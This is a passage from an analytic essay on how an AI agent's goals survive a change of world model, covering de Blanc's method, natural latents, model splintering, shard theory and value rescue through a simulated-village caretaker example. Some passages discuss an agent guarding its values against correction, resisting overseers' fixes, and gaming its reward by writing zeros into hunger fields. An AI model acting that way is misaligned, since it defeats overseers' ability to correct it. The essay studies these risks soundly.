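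The two models simulate each other only roughly. Suppose the agent is on new square 4 and moves right. The map sends new square 4 to old square 3, the old model predicts a move to old square 4, and the return map sends that to new square 5, which is correct. If the agent moves left instead, the old model predicts a move from old square 3 to old square 2. The return map sends that to new square 2 with probability 0.715 and to new square 3, the correct square, with probability only 0.270.

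The translation preserves this goal because the agent's sensors single out the right end of the corridor, but it would not preserve a goal about the middle. If the agent had wanted to stand on old square 2, the translated utilities would be 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0, so the new middle square would be worth about half as much as the best one. That's a reasonable compromise, but the old goal gives no reason to prefer it to 0 or 1.

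### Where leaving a simulation breaks the method

The method depends on the agent's sensors staying the same, as a goal about percepts does, and also on its motors staying the same. De Blanc leaves new sensors and motors to others, along with time steps of a different length and continuous models. A caretaker that moves from its village to the city may need all of these extensions at once. It used to issue commands such as "give a sack to villager 12", and now it steers vans. An action that exists only in the city has no old transition matrix to be compared with. Once camera images replace the old feed, $A_1$ and $A_0\phi$ have different rows.

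An engineer could get round this with an adapter that turns camera images into something like the old feed. But the engineer would have to specify which pixels count as a villager and when to draw a red bar above one. That would mean translating the goal by hand, leaving no translation for the method to do.

Leaving the village also removes the reason to expect the two models to be similar, because an accurate model of the village need not look much like an accurate model of the city. De Blanc's assumptions hold up better if the caretaker stays and learns that the village runs on a computer. In that case its sensors and motors don't change, and both of its ontologies describe the village.

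Another difficulty is that every new state must have some old counterpart, because each column of $\phi$ adds up to 1. Suppose, in a variant that isn't in de Blanc's paper, that the corridor does have four squares, but a door at its right end leads to a room. The room's utility will be the last number in its column of $\phi$, the share that matches the old right end. If the room happens to give the sensor reading "right end", the sensor terms pull this share up towards 1, and the room becomes about as good as the goal. If the reading is "neither end", they pull the share down. How much the agent values the room therefore depends on which reading its sensors happen to give there. No column can express the more accurate answer, that the old goal did not cover rooms.

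For the caretaker, De Blanc's map would have to match every state of the city to some mixture of village states, so a general election would correspond to some number of fed villagers. The map would also produce matches if the goal turned out to rest on a mistake. The Tartu thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* calls such goals "warrantless" and gives the example of looking for a sister who doesn't exist. The map would match each state of the sisterless world to old states in which there was a sister, so the agent would keep looking for her.

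In other cases the method finds too many good maps. In a second invented corridor, the agent's sensors report only "end" or "not end", so the two ends look the same to it. Its only action is a step in a random direction. It prefers to be at the right end, and then learns that the corridor has five squares, not four. If we follow any map $\phi$ with a reflection that swaps old square 1 with old square 4 and old square 2 with old square 3, and adjust $\phi^{-1}$ to match, every term in the total keeps its value, because the reflection leaves the old corridor's matrices unchanged. But the translated utility function now assigns more utility to the left end. The agent's preference between the ends would therefore depend on the random numbers the program used to start its search.

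Because the method requires that labels make no difference, it can't distinguish between symmetric parts of any model. Suppose the caretaker could give a sack only to the nearest villager, not to one it picked by number, and that villagers 12 and 57 shared a house, had the same habits and looked alike in its feed. The method could not then tell them apart. This wouldn't matter if the caretaker's preference were only about how many villagers are fed, but a caretaker attached to villager 12 in particular might be attached to villager 57 after the translation.

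### Natural latents

De Blanc compares two whole models that the agent already has. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider single concepts instead. They look for conditions under which an agent can be sure that a concept will carry over into another ontology, even one it knows nothing about.

They describe two agents, Alice and Bob, but we can think of the caretaker before and after its shift. Both agents predict two observable things, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each explains the connection between them with latent variables of its own, $\Lambda^A$ for Alice and $\Lambda^B$ for Bob. The result depends on these conditions:

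- Agreement on observables: Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$. They may disagree about other observables.
- Mediation: $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given the latent, so that $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$. The latent accounts for everything that one observable reveals about the other.
- Redundancy: $X_1$ alone is enough to determine the latent, and so is $X_2$ alone.

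A latent is natural if it satisfies both mediation and redundancy. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. Measuring any fair-sized chunk of the gas gives a good estimate of the temperature, and someone who knows the temperature can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one chunk by examining a distant chunk.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that, if the agents agree on the observables and both latents mediate, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of whatever latent Bob uses if and only if hers is natural. If her latent is natural, either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone determines it, so it is information they share. By mediation, Bob's latent accounts for all the information they share, so it must determine Alice's latent. Conversely, Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent, since $X_1$ trivially accounts for its own connection with $X_2$. Alice's latent must then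 be a function of $X_1$, and by the same reasoning of $X_2$, which is the redundancy condition.

An agent whose utility depends on a natural latent can therefore translate its goal. Since $\Lambda^A = f(\Lambda^B)$ for some function $f$, the agent can replace $U(\Lambda^A)$ with $U(f(\Lambda^B))$, which has the same form as de Blanc's $U \circ \phi$. The theorem guarantees that $f$ exists, but the agent still has to find it.

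Few latents satisfy the conditions exactly, and many sets of observables have no interesting natural latent. The theorem tolerates small errors, which Wentworth and Lorell measure by entropy, the uncertainty that remains about one variable for someone who knows another. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median result (heads or tails, whichever came up more often), and repeats this with a second batch of 1,000 flips. The two medians nearly always match unless the coin is almost fair. If she knows one batch, her remaining uncertainty about the median of the other is about 0.058 bits on average. The theorem implies that someone who knew the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

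This could help a caretaker that stays in the village. Suppose villager 12 has a red or a green bar at noon, and an hour later he walks to the granary or to the fields. If he goes to the granary exactly when he is hungry, then "villager 12 is hungry" is a natural latent over the colour and the walk. The caretaker then learns that the village is software, and its new model describes values in memory. If this model makes the same predictions about the colour and the walk and explains why they go together, it contains enough information to tell whether villager 12 is hungry. The caretaker can then keep its goal, however strange its new variables are. It has no such guarantee for the villager's sleep behind a closed door, unless that sleep shows up in two separate things it observes.

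The city has no hunger bars, so the agents disagree on the observables. The company could look for two other observables that the village and the city share, such as how fast people walk and how much they eat at their next meal. In the village, either might be enough to reveal hunger. But people in a city sometimes walk slowly because they are old or have time to spare, and eat little because they dislike the food. Neither observable then determines hunger, so redundancy fails, and the probabilities probably differ as well. The concept of a sack's weight has a better chance of carrying over, provided that sacks in the village fall and stretch ropes as real ones do. The theorem gives the most assurance about concepts that the simulation copied faithfully, which did not include hunger in this village.

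Any simulation will agree with the real world only approximately, and a preference might fail to translate even when the agreement is very close. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* proves that two agents can make nearly the same predictions, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and still have natural latents that do not correspond. A commenter doubted whether the counterexample resembles the realistic case of two agents that learned from somewhat different data. The doubt seems fair, and somebody would need to settle it before relying on the theorem here.

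The company could also include the city in the training. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* starts from the puzzle of why the redness of a marker and the redness of a car are the same thing. It proves that if a latent is natural over a mixture of distributions, and stays natural when the mixture's weights change, then it is approximately natural over each distribution in the mixture. If the caretaker's training mixed village scenes with city scenes, and "hungry" met this condition, it would be one concept that applied in both places. This approach requires city scenes, which an agent trained only in the village doesn't have.

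A newer theory, Sam Eisenstat's condensation (2025), has the same limit. It responds to the worry, described in *A summary of condensation*, that there is no single right way to divide a model of the world into concepts. According to *Elementary condensation*, its main claim is roughly that any two agents who organise the same data well enough will agree on the concepts in it. But *Condensation and relevance* points out that condensation, like the theory of natural latents, assumes that the agents' models already correspond on a few given variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments. The caretaker can't rely on such readings, because it loses its instruments when it leaves its village.

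### Model splintering

Armstrong's model splintering allows for new situations that have no old counterpart. In *Model splintering formalism*, a model $M = (F, E, Q)$ consists of features $F$ and a probability distribution $Q$, plus a set $E$ of environments in which the model applies. A new model $M^* = (F^*, E^*, Q^*)$ is a refinement of $M$ if there is a map $q$ from some of the new environments onto all the old ones, and the new model's predictions about those environments are at least as good as the old model's.

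The map $q$ runs from new to old, like de Blanc's $\phi$, but it doesn't have to cover everything. It can leave out the room beyond the corridor. Suppose the agent has a reward function $R$ over the old environments. A refactoring of $R$ is a new reward function $R^*$ with

$R^*(e^*) = R(q(e^*))$

for every new environment $e^*$ that has an old counterpart. Elsewhere $R^*$ can take any values at all, so Armstrong restricts attention to natural refactorings, which have to be simple in some sense. If there is exactly one natural refactoring, the agent can use it. If there is none, or more than one, the refinement splinters the reward function.

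Take the descriptions that always went together in the village. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of individuals who have eaten, who have a low hunger level and who are healthy, then

$R^* = \alpha a + \beta b + \gamma c$

is a refactoring of the caretaker's reward for any weights that add up to 1. In the city the three numbers differ, and each of them on its own is a simple thing to count. So the move splinters the reward. A great deal depends on the word "natural", and Armstrong leaves it to some unspecified standard of simplicity. But his definition can return the verdict that de Blanc's method could not, which is that the old goal doesn't settle the matter.

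Under this definition, an agent that changes its ontology in small steps should check for splintering against its original training each time, and not just against its most recent ontology. Suppose the caretaker's first model of the village contains only coloured bars, and its reward counts the green ones. It moves to a city full of screens and, still modelling only bars, extends the reward in the obvious way to all green bars. Later it acquires the concept of a person. By then its reward is clearly about bars, so nothing splinters at this step either. If it had compared its final model directly with the village, it would have found that the reward might have been about bars or about people.

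*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer co-authored by Armstrong, illustrates splintering with the concept of death. Before the 20th century, people defined death as the stopping of the heart. A police AI with this definition would now arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients. The old definition worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always went together, until medicine separated them. People then redefined death as brain death, and they may have to revise it again if doctors learn to repair brains. Franklin and colleagues think every concept outside mathematics refers to a bundle of correlated features that could separate in the same way.

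Their remedy is concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to a new setting while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. People did roughly this with "death", and they could choose brain death over heart death because they already had views about what made death matter. A caretaker that knows only village records has no such views about being fed, so it couldn't tell which part of the meaning was worth preserving.

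An algorithm can at least list the possibilities. *CoinRun* (2023) describes ACE, a proprietary algorithm for concept extrapolation that uses diversification and unlabelled data from the new environment. It also describes a related method, DivDis, which diversifies by training one model with several outputs and penalising them for making related predictions on the unlabelled examples. If DivDis were applied to the caretaker, one output might learn to track green bars and another to track people who have eaten. The company could then use city scenes where the outputs disagree to identify what it has to decide.

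If nobody can decide between the possible extrapolations, *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests that the AI take a conservative mix of them. One way is to maximize whichever reward is lowest, but the result depends on the units. Suppose one candidate reward counts how many of the 100 original villagers are fed, and another counts how many people are fed in total. The first can't exceed 100, so once all the villagers are fed, the agent gains nothing by feeding anyone else. If both rewards were percentages, the agent would keep the villagers fed and put the rest of its effort into feeding the world's eight billion people. A conservative mix therefore needs a rule for comparing the candidates, and nothing in the village supplies one.

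### Two cautious rules

A designer who distrusts all of these translations might restrict them. One cautious rule lets the agent use any model to make predictions but assign value only in the terms of its original ontology. A more permissive rule lets the agent adopt a translated goal once it gives the same evaluations as the old goal in the cases to which the old goal applied. The agent keeps the old goal until a translation passes this test, even if none ever does.

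Anchoring works best for a caretaker that stays in the village. It can learn all about the computer and still act as though fed villagers were what mattered. But it still needs a translation, because to judge a plan made in its new model, it has to know which village state the plan would lead to, and $\phi$ provides this. De Blanc's $U \circ \phi$ is itself a kind of anchoring, because all the values it assigns come from old states.

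The old terms may also be too coarse to rule out a shortcut that is visible only in the new model, such as writing a zero into every hunger field. This earns a perfect score in the caretaker's original ontology. In the village, the agent never had a reason to distinguish a low hunger level from a meal. In the city, an anchored caretaker would either find nothing of value or misclassify people as villagers, and it could not notice its mistake in either case.

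The agreement rule is better at catching bad translations, but whether it accepts a translation can depend on how strict it is, as the corridor example shows. The rule sends each old square to the new ontology with $\phi^{-1}$ and compares its translated utility there with its original utility. For the goal of standing at the right end, the two match to within 0.001. For the goal of standing on old square 2, that square gets 0.851 when it should get 1, and old square 3 gets 0.142 when it should get 0. A lenient rule would accept this translation because the order of preference is still right, but a strict rule would reject it and leave the agent valuing squares in a corridor that it knows is the wrong length.

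But a round trip cannot reveal that a map is mirrored. In the corridor with identical ends, the reflected map swaps left and right on the way out and swaps them again on the way back, so the agent gets all its old verdicts back unchanged. To catch the error, the agent would need to check specific occasions that it can recognise in its new ontology without using the map, such as a remembered visit to the right-hand end.

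The caretaker's records of the village contain plenty of such occasions, which would rule out a translation that took hungry villagers for fed ones. But translations into green bars, memory records or people would all fit every scene, so the agent can't use the agreement rule to choose among them.

Armstrong calls it splintering when several natural translations all fit the old cases. A designer can instruct the agent to stop and ask a person whenever this happens. Under the agreement rule, the caretaker would find that "feed the villagers" and "feed whoever is hungry" both fit its records, and it would ask the company which was meant before spending any of its money. Anchoring would not lead the caretaker to ask, because it would never compare the candidates. The agreement rule with this instruction is therefore the better choice for an agent that will leave its simulation.

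## Whether a change of ontology would change an agent's values

An agent follows a cautious rule for translating its goal only if somebody builds the rule into it. The caretaker's company built in no such rule. The caretaker learned its attitudes by trial and error, and a change in its ontology could alter them even if nobody has planned for that. According to one argument, we have no good reason to expect them to survive.

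### The argument for change

1. An agent stores its attitudes in terms of the concepts in its world model.
2. When the agent meets a larger world, it replaces those concepts with better ones.
3. Nothing in its training determines which new concepts the attitudes will attach to.
4. So the agent's earlier values do not determine its later ones.

This conclusion is weaker than a prediction that the values will change. The caretaker could arrive in the city and, by luck, do exactly what the company hoped. Something other than its earlier values might also determine what it does there.

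It is also unclear what would count as a change. Suppose the caretaker starts to feed hungry strangers. We could say that its attitude to villagers has become an attitude to people, or that it is applying the same attitude to more cases. We could test this by putting the caretaker back in the village. If it let the villagers starve, its values would have changed under any interpretation. But if it fed them as usual, we would learn little, because attitudes to reward, to green bars and to people all led to the same conduct there. The disagreement is therefore mostly about new cases, which the earlier attitude did not settle.

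### Values as many small dispositions

The premise that attitudes are stored in concepts suggests an agent with a single goal, such as the caretaker's formula $U$. Shard theory instead treats an agent's values as a collection of "shards", each of which influences the agent's decisions in certain situations. For example, a person might want pretzels whenever a bag is nearby and otherwise never think of them.

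In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, uses shard theory to describe how an AI could learn to care about diamonds and still care about them after becoming much more intelligent than people. He made up the details and doesn't claim that events would happen that way. He wanted to show that a very simple method, rewarding the AI when it goes near diamonds, might work.

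The AI in his story first learns about the world from a large, varied dataset and then learns to act by imitating people, so it has a concept of a diamond before it has any reason to want one. Its trainers reward it for approaching diamonds and penalize it for approaching other things, such as a sapphire, a white shiny object or five chairs. The AI doesn't yet know about the training process, so it can't fake its reactions. Training can probably produce the right behaviour most easily by connecting the existing concept of a diamond to the act of approaching, and so a diamond shard forms. The trainers then set harder tasks, such as chess games and mazes, with a diamond at the end of each. They also offer the AI gambles, and reward it for choosing a 50% chance of five diamonds, which yields 2.5 on average, over two for certain.

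As the AI's world model improves, it might develop stranger and more efficient concepts that could replace "diamond". Turner argues that the diamond concept has "job security". Whenever the AI reaches a diamond and gets a reward, training strengthens the shard that led it there, which uses the diamond concept. Because that shard already leads to the reward, training creates little pressure to build a competing shard around a newer concept.

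Eventually the AI can think about its own shards, and it notices that they sometimes interfere with each other. For example, it might go to look at a nearby diamond and miss a chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. A consistent policy can satisfy all the shards better, so the AI merges them into a stable utility function. Diamonds have a large weight in that function because the diamond shard was the strongest.

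Shards still depend on concepts, so a change of ontology remains a threat in Turner's picture, but it can affect some shards and spare others. Suppose the caretaker has one shard for carrying grain to villagers with red bars and another for staying close to a power supply. In the city, only the power supply shard is still activated. Neither shard has changed, but the caretaker now behaves like an agent that cares mainly about electricity. Turner recognises this danger for his own AI, which might follow its diamond shard in training and a power-seeking shard once people start to use the AI.

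A concept's job security also lasts only as long as the rewards do. After the caretaker leaves the village, it gets no reward for feeding villagers. If it keeps learning in the city, any new rewards will strengthen whatever concepts led to them.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied to Turner in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. He argued that tasks which require thought would also give the AI goals about understanding the world and using its memory efficiently, along with goals about glittering things, cut stones and being close to diamonds. When the AI began to reflect on these goals, the result would depend heavily on how it resolved conflicts between them. Soares observes that most people probably couldn't kill a hundred thousand others one by one, yet people can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this inconsistency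 might decide to care more about distant people, or less about those nearby. The strongest feeling won't necessarily survive reflection. Someone who greatly enjoys mocking a rival group and feels only slightly uneasy about it might keep the unease and lose the enjoyment.

In the comments on Soares's post, Turner answered that an AI which judges plans mainly by how many diamonds they produce would reject a plan to adopt values that don't include diamonds, since it would lead to fewer diamonds. He accepted that powerful shards may remove a weak one that opposes them, as kindness might remove the pleasure in mockery, but said that shards which only compete for resources could be reconciled. For example, an AI that wanted both diamonds and staples could use one kind of comet for diamonds and another for staples.

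Turner's answer works only if the diamond shard is active while the AI reflects. One commenter expected reflection to favour whichever shards are most closely tied to planning, such as a drive to do science or to gain power. The AI would then treat its other shards the way people treat the urge to eat ice cream when they see it, as something to plan around rather than a basic moral value. Another commenter pointed out that self-reflection is a situation like any other, so trainers could put the AI in it and reward conclusions that favour diamonds. The caretaker had plenty of practice at carrying grain, but nobody trained it to think about why it should continue.

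Turner and Soares also had different goals in mind. The original *diamond maximizer* problem is to write a formula for an agent that would create as much diamond as possible if run on an impossibly large computer. Soares thought Turner's story would teach us little about how to give an agent such a precise goal. Turner replied that he hadn't tried to solve that problem and thought MIRI should not have chosen it. He would be satisfied with an AI that made lots of diamonds and did other things too. A value can survive in Turner's sense, as one of several, even if Soares is right that nobody knows how to make it the only one.

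### Concepts that remain in use

The argument for change also assumes that concepts of the larger world replace the agent's old ones. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give a reason to doubt this in *Embedded Agency*. An agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world, so it can't track every particle. It needs high-level models, which describe things like tables and chairs, in addition to any low-level model. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that everything people value exists only in high-level models, and that this is why we can keep our values when our knowledge of the low level changes radically.

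If the company tells the caretaker that its village is software, the caretaker gains a low-level model of bits in a computer's memory. But predicting an hour of village life bit by bit would take about as much computing power as running the simulation. The caretaker will therefore keep thinking in terms of villagers and sacks, and because it has added concepts without replacing any, its attitudes can stay the same.

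Demski and Garrabrant note that a high-level model may contradict a low-level one. This may be harmless, because high-level models are only approximations, or it may mean that one of the models needs revision. For example, if the caretaker learned that villager 12's sleep was never simulated, it would have to correct its high-level model as well.

In a footnote, Demski and Garrabrant add that they would also like to be able to say what happens to values if the high level itself shifts radically. The caretaker faces this situation when it moves to the city. In the village, its limited computing power gave it a reason to keep using the concept of a villager, because the concept let it make predictions with little computation. In the city, predictions based on that concept are poor no matter how much computation the caretaker uses.

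### What an agent can protect

Even if training doesn't determine which new concepts the attitudes attach to, the agent might make sure that they attach to the right ones. An agent that wants the villagers fed has a reason to keep wanting this, because a future version of itself that wanted something else would feed fewer of them. The AI in Turner's story reasons this way about diamonds. It installs tripwires that restore an earlier copy of itself if its values drift. It can also test changes on a separate copy first and refuse any update that it can't interpret.

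These precautions help against drift that the agent can recognise. But when its ontology changes, the agent has to know what would count as keeping its goal before it has translated that goal. Suppose the caretaker is considering two translations. $V_1$ counts how many of the original 100 villagers are fed, and $V_2$ counts everyone who is fed, villagers included. In the village, both give the same number as $U$. In the city, the caretaker has enough money either to pay for the electricity that keeps the old computer running or to feed 5,000 people, but not both.

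| | Run the old computer | Feed people in the city |
|---|---|---|
| Value according to $V_1$ | 100 | 0 |
| Value according to $V_2$ | 100 | 5,000 |

A caretaker that has adopted $V_1$ will see a switch to $V_2$ as a loss of 100. One that has adopted $V_2$ will see a switch to $V_1$ as a loss of 4,900. In general, if $\pi_i$ is the policy that does best according to $V_i$, then

$\mathbb{E}[V_i \mid \pi_i] \geq \mathbb{E}[V_i \mid \pi_j]$

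for every other candidate $j$. Once the agent has adopted a translation, it will therefore want to keep it, whichever one it is. Its original goal can't break the tie, because $U$ applies only to states of the village, where the two translations agree. The agent's desire to protect its goal makes the translation last but does nothing to make it correct.

Before it commits to a translation, the agent can keep its old world model and its records, and put off anything it couldn't undo, such as letting the old computer stop. These steps make sense whichever translation is right. An agent that expected a discovery to disturb its goal could also avoid making the discovery. The rule of refusing any update it can't interpret might have this effect even if the agent didn't intend it.

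Demski and Garrabrant argue that, for an agent of this kind, keeping its own goals over time is not deeply different from building a successor that shares them. They compare the successor to someone trying to help a toddler achieve its goals. The helper may find that the toddler's ontology doesn't make sense, and that the right questions could make the toddler seem to want almost anything. The caretaker in the city would have a similar problem with its earlier self. It could sincerely try to respect its earlier goals and find that they don't determine what to do about shops and strangers.

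A company may not want its agent to be good at protecting its own goals. *Ontological Crisis* points out that if an AI re-evaluates its preferences, people may detect the change and safely fix it, or may not notice until something goes wrong. An agent that had settled on $V_1$ and was determined to keep it would have a reason to resist the fix.

### Changes of belief in people

People have been through many changes of ontology. A student of quantum mechanics learns that particles generally have no definite position, which conflicts with almost everything the student believed about matter. But the student still likes the same music and cares about the same friends. Losing religious faith can have a very different effect. According to the forum LessWrong, a former believer has to reconstruct their preferences to fit the new view of the world.

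In *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written widely on decision theory, suggests why learning physics has so little effect on our values. He thinks we have little idea how to translate our utility functions into a new model, and that in practice we keep our old ontology and utility function and add some rules of thumb for using the new physics in limited circumstances. The student uses a wave function to solve an exercise, then thinks about the journey home in terms of buses and streets. If Dai is right, the student's values survive because the student still lives by the old ontology, so the case gives little evidence about an agent that replaces its ontology.

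This arrangement works less well when an agent discovers something about itself. Dai came to suspect that some problems about selfishness, and about pain and happiness, were ontological crises. If a machine made an exact copy of a selfish man, for example, he might not be able to work out from his concern for "me" which of the two to favour. Turner leaves a similar question open in his diamond story. His AI might believe that it is a robot and then learn that it is running on computers spread across a server farm. If it valued being near diamonds, it would no longer be clear what had to be near them. A caretaker disposed to feed "the villager in front of me" would have the same difficulty once it was in charge of a fleet of vans, because "in front of me" could mean in front of any of them.

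The physics student learns that friends consist of strange particles, but the friends the student values still exist, while the former believer concludes that God never did. It also matters how much of a person's conduct depended on the belief. Someone who gave to the poor only because God commanded it has lost their reason, while someone who also pitied the poor still has one. Ordinary rewards also matter. The student enjoys lunch as much after the lecture as before it, but a person who leaves a church may lose friends and a weekly routine. The table applies these comparisons to the caretaker.

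| Change | Do the valued things still exist? | Do the old concepts still predict everyday events? | Do the old rewards continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student learns quantum mechanics | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A believer loses faith | No | In part | In part |
| The caretaker learns that its village is software | Yes, as data | Yes | Yes |
| The caretaker moves to the city | Only while the old computer runs | No | Only if the company provides them |

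Judged by these features, moving to the city threatens the caretaker's values more than learning that its companions were simulated. That discovery could still affect an agent that cared about them only because it believed they had minds.

People also change their conduct when they get new options. In the discussion of Soares's post, a sceptical commenter asked whether people would stop having children as they became smarter and more powerful. Another replied that they had moved partly in that direction. People with more education and income tend to have fewer children, some of them keep pets instead, and contraception has separated sex from reproduction. Many people have also left religions that encouraged large families. The sceptic answered that almost nobody in rich countries gives up having children for the sake of education. That is a fair objection to predicting that a value will vanish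 altogether, but people do have fewer children, and it is hard to say what this shows about their values. Their wishes may have changed, or contraception may have revealed that many of them had wanted sex more than children all along. If the caretaker neglects the hungry in a city full of green screens, we may be just as unsure whether it has stopped caring about hunger or never did.

The human cases may also make values look more durable than they would be in an AI. People's bodies keep making them hungry, tired and lonely whatever they believe about physics. This keeps many of their attitudes in place, and an AI may have nothing as constant to do the same.

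### Rescuing the utility function

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky considers what an agent should do after such a discovery. He argues that when something we value turns out to consist of something else, we should by default feel the same way about that something else. He imagines a species that values warmth for its own sake and whose scientists discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Its members could despair because physics contains no basic heat, or they could decide that warm water is as warm as ever and that particle motion is what they had valued all along.

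Yudkowsky recommends the second response. Physics has shown that heat is not basic, but people who despair at this are also assuming that only basic things are worth valuing, which physics hasn't shown. He suggests asking how someone would feel if they had grown up knowing the facts and had never heard that they were upsetting. That person would probably just like warm summers.

Yudkowsky admits that consistency alone doesn't favour this response. An agent that has stopped caring about warmth is consistent, and so is one that cares about warmth as particle motion. Neither wants to become the other. A confused agent that only wants to resolve its confusion could therefore become either, so Yudkowsky has to appeal to the agent's existing intuitions. He thinks most people who consider it will feel that it makes little sense to end up valuing nothing.

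This same admission leads to the best objection to using the principle to predict an AI's behavior. The appeal can succeed with people because they still have feelings about warmth and can't delete them. As Yudkowsky observes, someone who has accepted that warmth is worthless may later reject that conclusion. An AI that could rewrite itself might delete the attitude while it was confused, and no argument would then give it a reason to restore what it had deleted. The principle also works only if the agent has suitable intuitions, and nobody knows whether the caretaker has any.

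An old value is harder to rescue if it was based on a mistake. Suppose the imaginary species had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and had decided that it valued caloric. If it looked for the nearest thing to caloric, it might end up valuing electricity. Yudkowsky proposes that it return to the feelings about warmth that it had before it adopted the theory. He treats religious ethics the same way. Someone who believed that goodness is whatever God wants, and then lost their faith, could look for the nearest thing to God, but might do better to return to the moral feelings that came before that belief.

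Going back can also discard too much. Yudkowsky mentions that Christian theology seems to have helped people conclude that slavery was wrong. A rule that discarded every moral belief with a factual mistake in its history might discard the belief that everyone has rights. He leaves open which beliefs to keep.

It's unclear what the caretaker would go back to. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who are born with a sense that their Hive Queen knows everything. If they discover that she doesn't, they have no earlier feeling to return to. The caretaker may have nothing to return to either. Or, worse, there may be only a habit of carrying grain towards red bars underneath its concept of a hungry villager, and returning to that habit wouldn't help anyone in the city.

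### Whether inquiry requires openness to change

Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, argues that an agent capable of radical inquiry can't hold its values so firmly. The orthogonality thesis is the view that intelligence and values are independent, so a very intelligent agent could have almost any goal. Gillis accepts that the range of possible minds is huge, but doubts that all of them would be stable.

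According to Gillis, people cope well with ontological crises because they have no single, fixed utility function. The same person wants slightly different things when fetching coffee in the morning and when walking across a campus in the evening. People also carry imagined versions of how others see things. When a disturbing idea arrives, all these versions work on it separately, some more successfully than others. As their results merge, values pass between them. The person gets through the crisis but may want somewhat different things afterward.

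Gillis infers that any AI able to do pioneering science would have to be open to similar changes, so an AI with a rigid goal of making paperclips could not do the thinking needed to take over the world. An AI capable of that thinking would first have drifted towards some other goal. Gillis speculates that drifting minds might tend towards a few common goals, such as keeping as many options open as possible, but concedes that this may not seem reassuring, because an AI with a different goal could be just as dangerous.

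The argument is weakest where it generalizes from people to every possible mind. Gillis makes the conclusion conditional on this loose structure being the only way through an ontological crisis. Human resilience shows only that it is one way. Dai's account of how people treat physics suggests another, in which the agent uses a new model for prediction but keeps its values defined in terms of the old one. An agent with a fixed utility function and a map like de Blanc's could do something similar. The AI in Turner's story has many competing shards, much like Gillis's many versions of a person, but it still guards against drift.

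Gillis could reply that such an agent's stability puts it at a disadvantage. It has to translate every new plan back into its old concepts before it can judge the plan, and it may miss opportunities it could see only with the new concepts. It might well make slower scientific progress than a more flexible rival. But the caretaker doesn't have to do pioneering science to drive vans and buy food, so it could work in the city for years with a rigid goal, even one about 100 villagers on a computer that the company had switched off.

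## The scale of the real world and the standing of simulated things

Even if the caretaker's idea of a fed person carries over to the city, the agent still has to decide how much each person counts. The real world has about 80 million times as many people as the village, and the villagers may still be running on the old computer.

### Four preferences that agree in the village

Let $n$ be the number of individuals the caretaker feeds, $N$ the number of individuals there are, and $v$ the number of original villagers it feeds. Training might have left it with any of these preferences:

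- the number fed, $n$
- the share fed, as a percentage, $100n/N$
- a total that stops mattering above 100, $\min(n, 100)$
- the welfare of these particular villagers, $v$

In the village, $N$ is 100, everyone the caretaker feeds is a villager, and $n$ never exceeds 100. So all four formulas equal $n$, and the caretaker acts the same way under each.

In a world of eight billion people, these goals no longer all lead to the same behavior. A caretaker that cares about the number of people fed will feed as many as it can, starting with those who are easiest to reach. One that cares about the share of people fed will do the same, as long as it can't change how many people there are. One that cares about the number only up to a cap of 100 will feed any 100 people and stop. One that cares about these particular villagers will pay the old computer's electricity bill to keep the simulation running,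 and ignore the city.

Suppose the caretaker can afford only one of two projects. It can keep the village going, which is certain to feed all 100 villagers, or fund research on a new crop, which has a one-in-a-million chance of feeding two billion hungry people and will otherwise feed nobody. The table gives each project's expected value if the first three preferences count villagers and people in the same way.

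| Preference | Keep the village going | Fund the crop |
|---|---|---|
| Number fed | 100 | 2,000 |
| Share fed (%) | 0.00000125 | 0.000025 |
| Total capped at 100 | 100 | 0.0001 |
| These villagers | 100 | 0 |

The first two preferences favour the crop by a factor of 20. A caretaker that cares about the number of people fed would choose the crop at any chance of success above one in 20 million, even though the crop would almost certainly fail and leave 100 villagers hungry. With the cap, success is worth no more than feeding 100 people, so the crop would have to be certain to succeed just to match feeding the village. If the safe project fed 100 strangers instead, a caretaker with the capped preference would value it just as much, but one attached to the villagers would see no value in it.

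Caring about the number of people fed and caring about the share lead to the same project here, but they can lead to very different choices when feeding people competes with something else. Suppose the caretaker also learned to look after its tools, and came to treat a broken shovel as half as bad as a hungry villager. In the village, the broken shovel counts as a loss of 0.5 under either preference, so feeding one more villager outweighs it. In the real world, feeding one more person still adds 1 to the number but only 0.0000000125 to the share. A caretaker that cares about the share would let almost 40 million people go hungry to save the shovel.

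The table also assumes that the caretaker counts only the individuals it feeds itself. In the village nobody ate unless the caretaker brought food, so training did not settle whether it also counts those who eat without its help. If it counts everyone who eats, it has no reason to feed anybody, because the billions of people who already eat every day without its help bring the capped total to its maximum.

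### Why a small world cannot reveal the preference

The caretaker places some value $f(n)$ on feeding $n$ individuals. In the village, $f$ can be tested only for $n$ between 0 and 100. Above 100, $f$ might keep rising at the same rate, level off or even fall, without changing any choice the caretaker makes in the village.

Training may not even determine the shape of $f$ below 100. If the outcome of every action is certain, the caretaker will make the same choices with $f(n) = \sqrt{n}$ as with $f(n) = n$, because both rise with $n$. But with the square root, the safe project is worth 10 and the crop only about 0.045, so the caretaker would keep the village going. Trainers could distinguish the two by offering gambles, as they do in Turner's diamond story. A caretaker that is indifferent between feeding 50 villagers for certain and an even chance of feeding 100 or none does not have the square-root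 preference, though it could still have the cap.

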